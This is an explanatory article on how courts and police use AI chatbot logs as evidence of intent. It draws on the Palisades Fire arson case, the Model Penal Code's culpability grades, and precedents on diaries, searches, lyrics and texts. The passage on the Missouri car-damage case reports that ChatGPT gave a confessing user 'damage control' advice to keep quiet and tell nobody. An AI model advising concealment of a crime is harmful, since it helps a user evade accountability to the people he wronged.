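# AI conversation logs as evidence of intent and mental state

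## What a chat log contains and what intent means in law

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, along with its timestamps and account data. In the past few years police, prosecutors, defendants and parties to civil lawsuits, mostly in the United States, have begun to use these logs as evidence of what someone intended, knew or felt. The hard part is usually inferring a state of mind from the words, and the law recognizes several that the words might prove.

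A short example comes from the fire that devastated Pacific Palisades, a neighborhood of Los Angeles, in January 2025. Investigators traced it to a smaller brush fire that started on a nearby hillside just after midnight on New Year's Day. At about 12:17 a.m., Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver who had been on the hill, got through to 911 to report the brush fire. During the call he typed into ChatGPT on his phone, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift [sic] because of your cigarettes." ChatGPT answered "Yes" and gave an explanation.

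An agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives presented this exchange to a judge in the ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025). Rinderknecht had made a three-minute screen recording of himself calling 911 and typing the question, and the agent inferred that he wanted to "create evidence regarding a more innocent explanation." Investigators had ruled out smoking as the cause of the fire, partly because of the weather that night. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* that a federal jury convicted Rinderknecht on two counts in November 2026, after an earlier trial ended in deadlock. According to his lawyer, prosecutors at the retrial put forward a theory that a cigarette started the fire. If a cigarette did start it, the question looks more like a worried near-admission than a staged excuse.

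### The parts of a log and where copies exist

The visible part of a log is a series of prompts and outputs. A prompt is whatever the user types or uploads, including photographs, contracts and spreadsheets. An output is the chatbot's reply, which may be a picture. In July 2024, Rinderknecht described a painting of a crowd running from a burning forest. ChatGPT generated the image, and the agent included it in the affidavit.

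A chatbot's replies can change what the user's prompts seem to mean. Jurors at the first trial heard that Rinderknecht repeatedly asked a chatbot for images of a city in flames and floods, and cursed at it when it replied that the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). Someone who read only his requests would miss the refusal and his reaction to it.

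Timestamps show the order of the conversation and let investigators match it with other records, such as phone locations and camera footage. The cigarette question matters mostly because of when it was asked. A month earlier, it would have looked like idle curiosity. Account data, such as a name, an email address and login records, connects the log to an account, but not necessarily to the person who was typing.

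Two further parts may not appear in the conversation window. Many chatbots have a memory feature, which carries facts from earlier conversations into later ones. A memory entry may be the software's paraphrase of something the user wrote months before, and it can affect a reply to a question that never mentions the subject. The other part is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company or an app developer gives the model and that the user normally does not see. These instructions can set the chatbot's tone, how readily it discusses violence, or a character for it to play. A lawyer who has only the prompts and outputs may think the user caused a change in the conversation that came from a hidden instruction.

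Copies of all this exist in several places, and they are not identical. The phone or computer may hold the app's own data, screenshots and recordings, and the browser may keep a history of visits and some cached pages. The company's servers hold the account's conversations. Many services also let users export their history as a file, which they can save anywhere. An employer that manages a company account may also be able to read the chats in it.

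The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* found that the transcripts in court cases had often come from searches of users' own devices. Companies also supply them. Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) quoted a statement, evidently OpenAI's, that "we responded to standard law enforcement requests related to this individual." It matters which copy a court sees, because a server record can include parts of the conversation that were not on the display when a screen recording was made. A screenshot may also survive after the user deletes the chat.

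### The grades of mens rea

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind." The best-known American scheme for grading it, in the *Model Penal Code*, has four grades, which are purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the code as a model for legislatures. It has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part, as the online casebook H2O's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows its wording closely.

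Suppose a man deliberately sets fire to dry brush on his own land, and the fire spreads and destroys his neighbor's cabin. His state of mind about the cabin could vary, and it matters because the code attaches a mental state to each material element of an offense. Here, that element is the damage.

He destroys the cabin *purposely* if that is his "conscious object": he lights the brush so that the cabin will burn. He does it *knowingly* if he only wants to clear the land but is aware that the cabin is practically certain to burn, because the brush grows right up to its walls. He does it *recklessly* if he realizes that the wind might carry sparks to the cabin and that the risk is substantial and unjustified, and he lights the brush anyway. His disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his position. He does it *negligently* if he never thinks of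 the wind although he should, and his failure to notice the risk is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

The difference between these grades can affect the length of a prison sentence. In *Borden v. United States*, Kagan (2021) announced the US Supreme Court's judgment that a crime requiring only recklessness cannot count as a "violent felony" under a statute that imposes a 15-year minimum sentence on some people who illegally possess guns. As the American Law Institute (2021) summarizes her reasoning, a reckless person shows insufficient concern about a risk of injury, while a person who acts with purpose or knowledge makes a deliberate choice with full awareness of the harm.

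A chat log bears on each grade differently. Purpose concerns what the man wanted, so the useful evidence would be in his prompts, such as a question about how to make a wooden wall catch fire. Knowledge and recklessness concern what he was aware of, so the chatbot's answers may matter more. If he asks whether it is safe to burn brush today and the chatbot answers that sparks could reach a building nearby, the log shows that he was warned before he struck the match, provided that he read the answer. A wrong but reassuring answer would help his defense, because the code treats a mistake of fact as a defense when it rules out the mental state that the offense requires. For negligence, the prosecution does not need to show that he thought about the cabin at all, so the weather report might be more useful evidence than the log.

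Not every statute uses these terms. Federal arson law requires that the defendant acted "maliciously." H2O's *MPC culpability definitions* says that this word has no fixed meaning and that the code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop it. Federal courts have defined it for arson. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Trial Memorandum* (2026) for the Palisades case, prosecutors give the definition as damaging property intentionally or "with willful disregard of the likelihood" that damage will result. The second half of that definition is much closer to recklessness than to purpose, so the government did not have to prove that Rinderknecht wanted to destroy a neighborhood. When the prosecutor Bill Essayli announced the charge, he blamed "a single person's recklessness" (Gizmodo, 2025).

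Under the *Model Penal Code*, the required mental state does not normally include knowing that one's conduct is a crime either. Rinderknecht's question was, on its face, about legal fault, and his view of the law would not settle anything the prosecution had to prove. The question is useful only as evidence of what he believed had started the fire, or of what he wanted others to believe.

### Motive, knowledge, planning and consciousness of guilt

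In everyday speech, people don't clearly separate intent from several related ideas, but a chat log may be good evidence of one of them and nearly worthless as evidence of the others.

Motive is the reason a person has for acting. It is usually not an element of a crime, and in the Palisades memorandum prosecutors described Rinderknecht's motive under a separate heading from the elements they had to prove. They wrote that in the few days before New Year's Eve he had told ChatGPT more than fifty times how he felt about a woman he had briefly dated. The messages are decent evidence that he was upset, and they make a motive of anger more plausible, but a great many people are upset on New Year's Eve and don't set fires. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*, Judge Anne Hwang also cautioned the jury at the first trial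 that the ChatGPT records were not evidence of the central arson claims, and she had admitted them as evidence of possible motive, state of mind or intent.

A person can know of a danger without wanting to do harm. The man who asks about sparks and wind shows that he knows of a danger, but a careful person would ask the same thing before deciding not to light a fire.

Planning means working out or preparing the act in advance. It is strong evidence of purpose when the details match what later happened, though a question about method can also come from a novelist, a frightened person or someone who has just watched a crime series. Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that Hisham Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT about putting a human in a garbage bag and a dumpster days before two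 students disappeared. He faces two murder charges and had entered no plea when Levenson wrote. The date of the question matters a great deal in that case, because the same question asked after the disappearance would point toward concealment.

Lawyers use the term "consciousness of guilt" for behavior after an event, such as lying, fleeing or destroying evidence, that suggests people believe they have done wrong. Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student whom police suspected of damaging 17 parked cars, asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me." He later pleaded guilty, TechSpot reported. Such a question helps identify who caused the damage but does little to establish the grade of mens rea, since a person who caused it through carelessness has much the same reason to worry about getting caught. Behavior after an event can also mislead about guilt. An ATF agent testified that Rinderknecht,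 after investigators had interviewed him, asked ChatGPT how to make sure that all media and messages were gone from an iCloud account. The agent took this as an attempt to destroy evidence, which may be right, but an innocent man under federal investigation might ask the same question because he had embarrassing files.

### Diaries, searches and texts

Lawyers tend to compare chat logs to older kinds of records. The prosecutors in the Palisades case called ChatGPT Rinderknecht's "confidant and diary." His lawyer, Steven Haney, told CNN that the government wanted the jury to "read a man's mind through a search bar." Each comparison favors the side that chose it, because people expect a diary to be sincere and a search to be brief and ambiguous. A chat log shares some features with both, and with a text to a friend.

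| Record | Audience | Expected privacy | Context | Who else contributed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | Usually only the writer | High | Often full, though writers skip what they already know | Normally nobody |
| Search history | A search engine | Often high at the moment of typing | A few words, seldom with a reason | Autocomplete may suggest part of the query |
| Text to a friend | One known person | Depends on the friend | Much of it unstated, because the two share a history | The friend, who can testify |
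| Chat log | Software that answers in conversational language | Often high, and often mistaken | Can run to thousands of exchanges | The chatbot, under instructions the user may never see |

Investigators value these logs in large part because users expect them to be private. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and attorney, told Levenson that suspects believe their conversations with AI will stay confidential and so ask very direct questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. People who expect privacy are more likely to be candid, which makes a log better evidence of what they thought. But people who feel unobserved also vent, fantasize and try out ideas they would never act on, so not every sentence in a log is a sincere statement of intent.

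A chat log's clearest advantage over a search history is context. In the murder trials of Karen Read, whom a jury acquitted of the most serious charges, lawyers disputed what a witness had meant by the Google search "(how) long to die in cold." Chatbot users often explain why they are asking, or their next few prompts make the reason clear. But investigators in the Palisades case had more than 8,000 interactions to choose from, and a dozen quotations selected from a record that large can make almost anyone seem obsessed.

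The last column of the table has no real equivalent among the older records. A chatbot may write most of the words in a log, and nobody can cross-examine it. When a friend writes half of a text conversation, he has his own memory of it, and a lawyer can question him about what he meant and how he understood the other person.

### How often logs reach court

The best available count comes from a 2026 Washington Post review of public records and local news stories. It found a dozen court cases from the previous two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. Some were criminal and others civil, including a teenager's lawsuit against social media companies in which defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history.

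The actual number is at least twelve and probably much higher. TechSpot noted that much of what police and litigants collect never becomes public. Detectives can use a log as a lead and never quote it. Prosecutors can show it to a defense lawyer during plea talks, and if the defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial where it would become an exhibit. Civil parties exchange documents privately and often settle. Judges also sometimes refuse to make one side give the material to the other. In February 2026, a federal court in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over records of her ChatGPT use, according to a list of rulings by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

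Counting cases by searching news stories also misses some, because a search finds murders far more easily than contract disputes. *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* (Felz and Seremetis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the head of a gaming company had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement. The Post counted twelve cases, while OpenAI alone disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025. The two figures measure different things, since a disclosure need not include any conversations or lead to a charge, and OpenAI's total excludes logs taken from a suspect's own phone.

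## How courts have treated diaries, searches, lyrics and fantasies

Judges have few rulings about chatbots, so they tend to start with older cases about diaries, search histories, song lyrics and private messages. Lawyers in those cases argued about whether the government may use a person's private words against him, and about the harder question of how far those words show what he meant to do.

### Private papers and self-incrimination

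Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may not force anyone to be "a witness against himself" in a criminal case. One could reasonably read this to cover a diary, and the US Supreme Court once took a view that supported that reading.

It did so in *Boyd v. United States* (1886). A firm had a contract to supply plate glass for a government building, and it could import glass duty-free to replace what it took from its own stock. It brought in 29 cases duty-free and then claimed the exemption for 35 more. The government suspected fraud and wanted the invoice for the earlier shipment to show that the firm had already used up its allowance. A judge ordered the partners to produce it. If they had refused, an 1874 statute would have let the court treat the government's allegations as confessed. They handed over the invoice under protest and lost the glass.

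The Supreme Court reversed. The justices reasoned that forcing a man to produce his private papers as evidence was equivalent to forcing him to testify. They also said the government has a claim to smuggled goods but not to a man's private books. Later courts took this to mean that police could not seize papers purely as evidence, even with a warrant, a reading that protected diaries almost completely.

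*Compulsion “To Be a Witness” and the Resurrection of Boyd* (Nagareda, 1999) describes a steady retreat from this position. The most important step for diaries was *Fisher v. United States* (1976). Taxpayers under investigation had collected papers from their accountants and given them to their lawyers, and the Internal Revenue Service ordered the lawyers to hand them over.

Justice Byron White, writing for the Court in *Fisher*, read the Fifth Amendment as a ban on compelled testimony. The government had not compelled anyone to write the papers, and a person who obeys a summons has to hand papers over but does not have to repeat what they say or swear that it is true. Handing them over can still communicate something, because it concedes that the papers exist, that he has them and that he believes they are the ones the government asked for. In *Fisher* the government already knew about the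 papers, so it would have learned almost nothing from receiving them.

The same reasoning allows most diaries to be used in court. The diarist wrote voluntarily, and police who seize the diary under a valid warrant have not compelled him to do anything. He has a better argument if prosecutors order him to produce it himself. The Fifth Amendment sometimes protects the act of producing a document even though it does not protect the contents, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production* explains. A chatbot user also writes voluntarily, but he often lacks this argument because the company supplies its own copy.

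*Fisher* did not fully settle the matter for diaries. The accountants' papers were not the taxpayers' own private papers, and White mentioned in a footnote that a subpoena for a personal diary might raise special privacy problems. In 1984, in *United States v. Doe*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied his reasoning to a business owner's records. A district judge later excused someone from producing personal records on the ground that *Doe* "concerned only business records," according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing. Some scholars think the Court erred. Lin (2021), in *Silence and Nontestimonial Evidence*, calls the current doctrine "neither logically nor historically credible" and wants a broader right to silence.

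### A notebook as proof of premeditation

Once admitted as evidence, a diary can badly damage a defense. Sirhan Sirhan shot Senator Robert F. Kennedy in Los Angeles shortly after midnight on June 5, 1968. Police found notebooks in Sirhan's bedroom. On a page dated May 18, he had written repeatedly that Kennedy must be assassinated, and he had given June 5 as the deadline.

Prosecutors used the notebooks at his 1969 trial to prove premeditation, which separates first-degree murder from lesser homicides. His lawyers did not deny that he had fired the gun, but argued that his mental capacity was diminished. A defense psychiatrist thought he had written the repetitive pages in a trance. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1972.

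The page was strong evidence because it contained a name, an act and a date that all matched the shooting. But both sides relied on the same sentences, and nobody could tell from the page alone whether its writer was coldly determined or ill.

### Searches before a death

A search query normally shows only that someone was interested in a subject at a certain time, so the prosecution needs other evidence to prove intent.

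In the New Jersey trial of Melanie McGuire, a gun purchase connected computer searches to the defendant and made idle curiosity a poor explanation for them. The remains of her husband, William, turned up in suitcases in the Chesapeake Bay in May 2004. Investigators found that in the weeks before he disappeared, someone had used the couple's home computer to search for undetectable poisons, gun laws and how to commit murder. The searches alone could not show which spouse had typed them. But McGuire had bought a revolver in Pennsylvania two days before her husband disappeared, and he had died of gunshot wounds. A jury convicted her of murder in 2007.

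At Casey Anthony's 2011 trial in Florida, prosecutors accused her of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, and suggested that she had used chloroform. They told the jury that someone had used the family's computer to visit a web page about chloroform 84 times. Anthony's mother testified that she had made the chloroform searches herself, after looking up chlorophyll. After testifying for the prosecution, John Bradley, who had designed the software that produced the figure, rechecked the data and found a single visit. His program had assigned MySpace's visit count to the chloroform page.

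Reading about chloroform 84 times suggests planning, but someone who read about it once may just have clicked on a link, so most of the inference depended on the number. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder, though it is hard to say how much the error contributed. Investigators also missed evidence that might have helped the prosecution. In 2012 the sheriff's office acknowledged that it had overlooked a search about "fool-proof" suffocation, made on the last day anyone saw the child alive, because its examiners had not checked the history of the browser used for it.

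### Fantasy and the Valle case

Among older cases, *United States v. Valle*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2015, most resembles one involving a long and lurid AI chat log. Gilberto Valle was a New York City police officer who spent his late evenings on the website Dark Fetish Network. He sent strangers photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussed kidnapping, torturing, killing and eating these women. In September 2012 his wife found disturbing images on the laptop they shared. She installed spyware, read chats about butchering her, moved out with their baby daughter and contacted the federal authorities.

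Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiracy to kidnap. They had to prove that he had really agreed with at least one other person to kidnap someone and that he specifically intended to do it, which corresponds roughly to "purposely" in the *Model Penal Code*. Agents and prosecutors reviewed thousands of his emails and chats with 24 people and classed his conversations with 21 of them as fantasy. They classed his exchanges with the other three as real because they contained names, dates and activities that someone would use in a real crime. The jury saw about forty of those messages, along with his internet searches, which included "how to kidnap someone." After a 13-day trial, it convicted him on March 12, 2013.

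The trial judge, Paul Gardephe of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, threw out the conspiracy conviction in 2014, and the appeals court agreed with him over one dissent. Both rulings depended on a comparison between the chats that prosecutors called "real" and those they called "fantasy." The judges found no material difference. In both sets, Valle haggled over fees, claimed to have watched his victims, and described equipment that he did not own. On the evening of July 12, 2012, he discussed kidnapping the same woman in two chats an hour apart, and prosecutors classified the first as real and the second as fantasy.

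The plans were also impossible. In the supposedly real chats, Valle agreed to lure his wife to India or Pakistan, to kidnap her former coworker in Manhattan and to kidnap another woman from her home in Ohio, all on February 20, 2012. No kidnapping took place that day. Gardephe observed that when a planned date passed, the participants moved on to another woman. None of them tried to learn the others' names or to speak by phone, and weeks or months could pass between conversations.

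Prosecutors relied on what Valle had done offline. Their best evidence concerned Kimberly Sauer, a college friend in Maryland. In July 2012 Valle sent an Englishman who called himself Moody Blues a document titled "Abducting and Cooking Kimberly: A Blueprint," with a target date and a list of materials. On July 20 he searched for how to kidnap someone and how to use chloroform, and two days later he had lunch with Sauer. Judge Chester Straub, who dissented, thought this was enough because the jury needed to find only one genuine accomplice and one intended victim. He accused his colleagues of examining the evidence in pieces and taking over the jury's job.

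The majority had a good answer, at least on the facts. Valle took his wife and baby to the lunch, and he had made a point of seeing Sauer on earlier trips to Maryland. The blueprint gave her a false surname and date of birth. Moody Blues asked twice for her address, and Valle claimed not to know it, although Sauer had given it to him in January. There is no evidence that he obtained any of the materials on the list. Prosecutors suggested that he withheld the details so that his partner would not go ahead without him, but they had no evidence for this, and it would be strange for a conspirator to keep an accomplice from finding the victim.

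The court accepted that searches "can provide some relevant proof of intent." The judges wrote that interest in a crime may be evidence of intent but does not prove it on its own, and that most people with criminal fantasies probably never act on them. They then applied the rule that a reasonable jury has to acquit if the evidence, even when read in the government's favor, supports guilt and innocence about equally. Valle had also looked up an acquaintance in a restricted police database, and the court reversed his conviction for that because the computer-crime statute was ambiguous. He had spent 20 months in detention before the judge sentenced him.

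*Valle* is narrower than it may look. The prosecution had to prove purpose and a genuine agreement, and it could not explain how it had separated the chats it called real from those it called fantasy. If Valle had bought chloroform or given Moody Blues the right address, the same chats might have supported a conviction.

### Lyrics and the word "rap"

Valle and his correspondents did not always label their fantasies as fantasies. Song lyrics are clearly a creative form, but prosecutors have often offered them as near-confessions.

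In November 2005 someone shot Lamont Peterson seven times in Willingboro, New Jersey. Peterson survived and named Vonte Skinner as the shooter. Both men sold drugs for the same man. Skinner admitted being there but denied the shooting. Police searched the car he had left behind and found three notebooks of violent rap lyrics, many in the first person under the name "Real Threat." The first jury could not reach a verdict. At the second trial a detective read lyrics aloud that fill thirteen pages of the transcript. That jury convicted Skinner of attempted murder, and he received a 30-year sentence.

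An appeals court reversed, and in *State v. Vonte Skinner* (2014) the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The prosecution had offered the lyrics to show motive and intent. Intent was not in dispute, because whoever shot Peterson seven times plainly meant to kill him, and Skinner's defense was that somebody else had done it. Motive was in dispute, but Peterson had already testified that Skinner was the drug group's enforcer, so the lyrics only bolstered his testimony. Skinner had written many of the lyrics long before the shooting, and there was no evidence that he had done any of the things they described. The court weighed their slight value as evidence against the danger that jurors would convict him for being a violent sort of person.

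The court pointed out that nobody presumes Bob Marley shot a sheriff or Edgar Allan Poe hid a body under his floorboards. It held that prosecutors may use fictional writing as evidence of motive or intent only if there is a "strong nexus" between its specific details and the circumstances of the crime, and if its value as evidence outweighs the prejudice it causes. Even then, the judge should remove whatever is inflammatory and irrelevant. But if a lyric contains an actual confession, or details of the crime that are not generally known, judges treat it like other direct evidence.

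It is not obvious how closely a lyric has to match the crime. One of Skinner's verses describes shots to the head and ribs of a man who wouldn't listen, which is close to what happened to Peterson. The court saw that resemblance as prejudicial because it might lead jurors to take the verse as fact. It contrasted the case with two in which other courts had admitted lyrics. In Kentucky, a man charged with murdering his wife had filmed himself rapping for nearly seven minutes about murdering her. In Indiana, police had found a man's stepmother dead in the trunk of his car, and he had written a lyric about the police pulling someone out of his trunk. The Kentucky video clearly matches the charge. The Indiana lyric is a closer call because bodies in trunks are not rare in crime fiction, though they are much rarer than gunshots.

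The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2799* (2022), now § 352.2 of the California Evidence Code, takes a similar approach. In a criminal case, the judge must treat a creative work as having minimal value as a literal account unless the defendant made it close in time to the crime, it is similar enough to the crime, or it includes factual details that were not public. Any one of these conditions can be enough, even timing alone, so the statute is looser than *Skinner* in that respect. The judge must also consider whether the work would lead jurors to see the defendant as violent by nature or would bring racial bias into the trial. The judge decides whether to admit the work away from the jury, considers any relevant expert testimony on the conventions of the genre, and gives reasons on the record.

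The statute covers any use of imagination in arranging words, forms or sounds, explicitly including visual art and literature. A prompt asking a chatbot for a story or a painting would arguably qualify. The statute would not have helped Jonathan Rinderknecht, whose request for a painting of a burning forest featured in the Palisades case, because he stood trial in federal court.

California's legislators cited psychological research. In a 1999 experiment by Stuart Fischoff, people thought worse of a young man who had written violent rap lyrics than of one who was charged with murder and had written none. *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) tested the effect of the label alone. Its 126 participants, recruited online, all read the same lyrics from a 1960s folk song, according to the School of Social Ecology at the University of California, Irvine. The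 researchers told half of them that the song was rap and the other half that it was country, then had them rate 14 statements about it on a scale from 1 to 9.

The researchers repeated the test with lyrics by Johnny Cash, using 235 readers according to Pacific Standard's *Rap Music Remains Uniquely Threatening*, or 244 according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Charis Kubrin*. A third experiment also varied the songwriter's race. In all three experiments, Dunbar and colleagues found that people judged identical lyrics more literal, more offensive and more in need of regulation when they thought the lyrics were rap. The songwriter's race made no difference.

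The finding about literalness matters most for questions of intent, because readers who take a song literally will treat a fictional act as a report or a plan. But the participants rated songs on a screen without hearing a trial or deliberating, so differences in their ratings may not carry over to verdicts. In a later experiment, Dunbar did ask for a verdict. People who believed the defendant guilty were more likely to treat his lyrics as an admission than people who read them outside a trial. If that happens in real trials, jurors may be using the lyrics to confirm a conclusion they have already reached.

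Avoiding the word "rap" in court would probably not be enough, because readers evidently recognize a genre from the words and apply their expectations about it. *Character judgements of rap music fans*, an experiment with 504 participants, combined three versions of a criminal accusation with five genre labels. About 86% of the participants took the lyrics for rap even when they were labeled as something else.

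### Messages to another person

In the Massachusetts prosecution of Michelle Carter, the words were a large part of the crime, not evidence of something else as in the cases above. Carter was 17 in July 2014 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who was 18 and had attempted suicide before, killed himself in his truck. They had rarely met in person and communicated mostly by text. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed a charge of involuntary manslaughter to go ahead in 2016. A judge convicted Carter after she gave up her right to a jury, and the court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

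The judge had what seems to have been the couple's entire text history, and Carter's messages changed over that time. As late as early June, she was urging Roy to get professional help. After he refused, she began helping him plan his suicide, dismissed his worries about his family and scolded him for delaying. A few messages from either period would have misrepresented the whole exchange.

The charge required "wanton or reckless" conduct, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Carter wanted Roy to die. It could show that she knew of the grave danger and chose to run the risk, or that an ordinary person in her place would have recognized the danger. The texts showed that she knew about his illness, his earlier suicide attempts and his doubts, and the appeals judges wrote that her recklessness was "not a close question."

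Causation was much harder to prove. The trial judge found that the texts were reckless but had not caused Roy's death. He convicted Carter for telling Roy on the phone that evening to get back in the truck after he had gotten out. No recording of the calls exists. The direct evidence of her words is a text she sent to a friend two months later, saying that she had told him to get back in and that his death was her fault.

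Massachusetts does not allow a conviction based solely on an out-of-court confession, so Carter's lawyers argued that nothing corroborated this text. The court disagreed. The rule requires only some evidence that the crime was real, and here there was a death, along with the earlier texts and phone records of two calls of more than forty minutes each. That evidence satisfies the rule, but it does little to confirm that she spoke those words. The prosecution had shown that Carter lied to her friends by text. Two days before Roy died, she told them he was missing, although she was in contact with him, and prosecutors argued that she wanted their attention. Someone who lies to her friends for attention may also lie when she confesses to them. The trial judge looked for independent support and found some in photographs of the truck, which fitted her description of the noise inside. The result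 is defensible, but the conviction depends heavily on one message being true.

### What carried weight

Specific details matter a lot in these cases, but mainly when outside evidence confirms them. Valle's blueprint had a title, a photograph and a date, but most of the facts in it were false. Sirhan's much shorter page matched what he later did. A detailed plan in a chat log therefore needs checking against outside evidence before anyone treats the detail as a sign of seriousness. The accuracy of the log itself also needs checking, as the miscounted visits in the Anthony trial showed.

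Real-world steps are usually the best check on whether someone's words reflect real intent. McGuire bought a gun, whereas Valle never acquired the rope. How much this matters depends on the mental state the prosecution has to prove. In a conspiracy or attempt case, a lack of such steps can be nearly decisive. Carter's case required only awareness of a risk, or even less, and the messages could establish that without any preparation by her.

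Writing can be sincere and alarming without being linked to the charged act. Skinner's notebooks might have reflected real anger, but they would still have revealed little about why anyone shot Peterson. The link is strongest when the writing mentions the victim or a circumstance that would be hard to guess.

Genre affects all of this because it determines whether a reader should take the words literally. An expert can explain the conventions of rap or horror stories to a judge, but conversations with chatbots have hardly any conventions yet. The same person may ask for a story, a joke and practical advice in one sitting without marking the switch from one to another. Someone who reads the log after a crime will be inclined to read every line as practical advice.

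## How police and opposing lawyers obtain a log

In the known criminal cases, police have often obtained chat logs from the suspect's own phone, often with the suspect's consent. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) quotes Michael Price, a litigator at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, as saying, "The short answer is that most people consent." Price was speaking from experience, not from a count. Warrants for devices seem to be the next most common route, followed by warrants to AI companies. Parties to civil lawsuits cannot get warrants, so they rely on discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant material before trial.

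### Consent to a phone search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so police normally need a warrant to search someone's phone. If the owner agrees to the search, police don't need a warrant or any evidence against the owner.

Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him, left an off-campus party drunk in the early hours of August 28, 2025. He damaged 17 cars in a parking lot at Missouri State University in Springfield, shattering windshields, denting hoods and breaking off mirrors. He began messaging ChatGPT at about 3:47 a.m., roughly ten minutes after he stopped. He asked how much trouble he was in and "what if" he had smashed up multiple cars. Over the next hour, he admitted the damage and asked whether he could go to jail.

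Police woke Schaefer at his apartment in September. He agreed to a search and gave them his iPhone and its password, and they arrested him several days later. The phone's location data put it near the parking lot at 2:49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4:04, according to a police statement quoted in Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence*. A student's phone near a campus parking lot is thin evidence on its own, but the chat made the case strong. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation with 200 hours of community service, a 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. curfew and a ban on alcohol.

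A consent search can give police the whole conversation, although the public may hear only a summary. The police statement mentioned that ChatGPT had urged Schaefer to "seek help." The log is 30 pages long, and Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) quotes parts in which the chatbot offered him "damage control." The chatbot advised him to keep a low profile and tell nobody, because texts and social media posts are evidence.

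The best time to contest a consent search is before it starts. The phone's owner can refuse, agree to show only part of it, or change his mind midway. Afterward he can argue only that his consent wasn't voluntary or that officers went beyond it. Judges consider all the circumstances when deciding whether consent was voluntary, and police don't have to tell him he may refuse. Unless the officers threatened him or pretended to have a warrant, he will probably lose, and a guilty plea usually ends the challenge.

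### A warrant for the device

If the suspect refuses, police have to show a judge probable cause, which means a fair probability that the phone holds evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe with some precision what officers may search for.

The best-known example is the fraud case against Bradley Heppner, a financial executive. When federal agents arrested him, they searched his home under a warrant and seized his devices. Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) reports that the devices held conversations in which he had asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for reports on possible defense strategies. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has pointed out that it did not share the data. A company's promise to resist government requests does not protect conversations that investigators can get from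 a user's own seized device.

Heppner fought over privilege, but a defendant can also ask the judge to exclude a log because the warrant lacked probable cause or was too broad. An officer who opens a chat app on a connected phone may see conversations stored only on the company's servers, and it is debatable whether a warrant for the phone covers them. American courts disagree about whether a judge can order a suspect to reveal the passcode to a locked phone, a dispute largely about the act-of-production reasoning from *Fisher*.

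A court may admit the log even if the defendant proves that the warrant was invalid. The good-faith exception allows this if officers reasonably relied on the warrant.

### A warrant to the company

Police may turn to the AI company when they can't find or unlock the user's device, or think the user has deleted something. The company can supply the conversations and the account data, including payment details. OpenAI's policy is to release conversation content only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent." The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) notes that the FBI nevertheless used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts.

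A user often can't contest such a warrant in advance because he may not know about it. The government doesn't have to notify him, and a court can order the company not to disclose it. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, had the chance because prosecutors had already charged him with defrauding the company's investors. In June 2026 his lawyers asked a federal judge in Manhattan to cancel a warrant to OpenAI, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his defense (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*).

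Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. She then let the warrant stand without deciding the privilege question, and left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Jonathan Rinderknecht also challenged the warrants in the Palisades case. Most defendants will have to object as he did, after the government has the material.

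### Carpenter, Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

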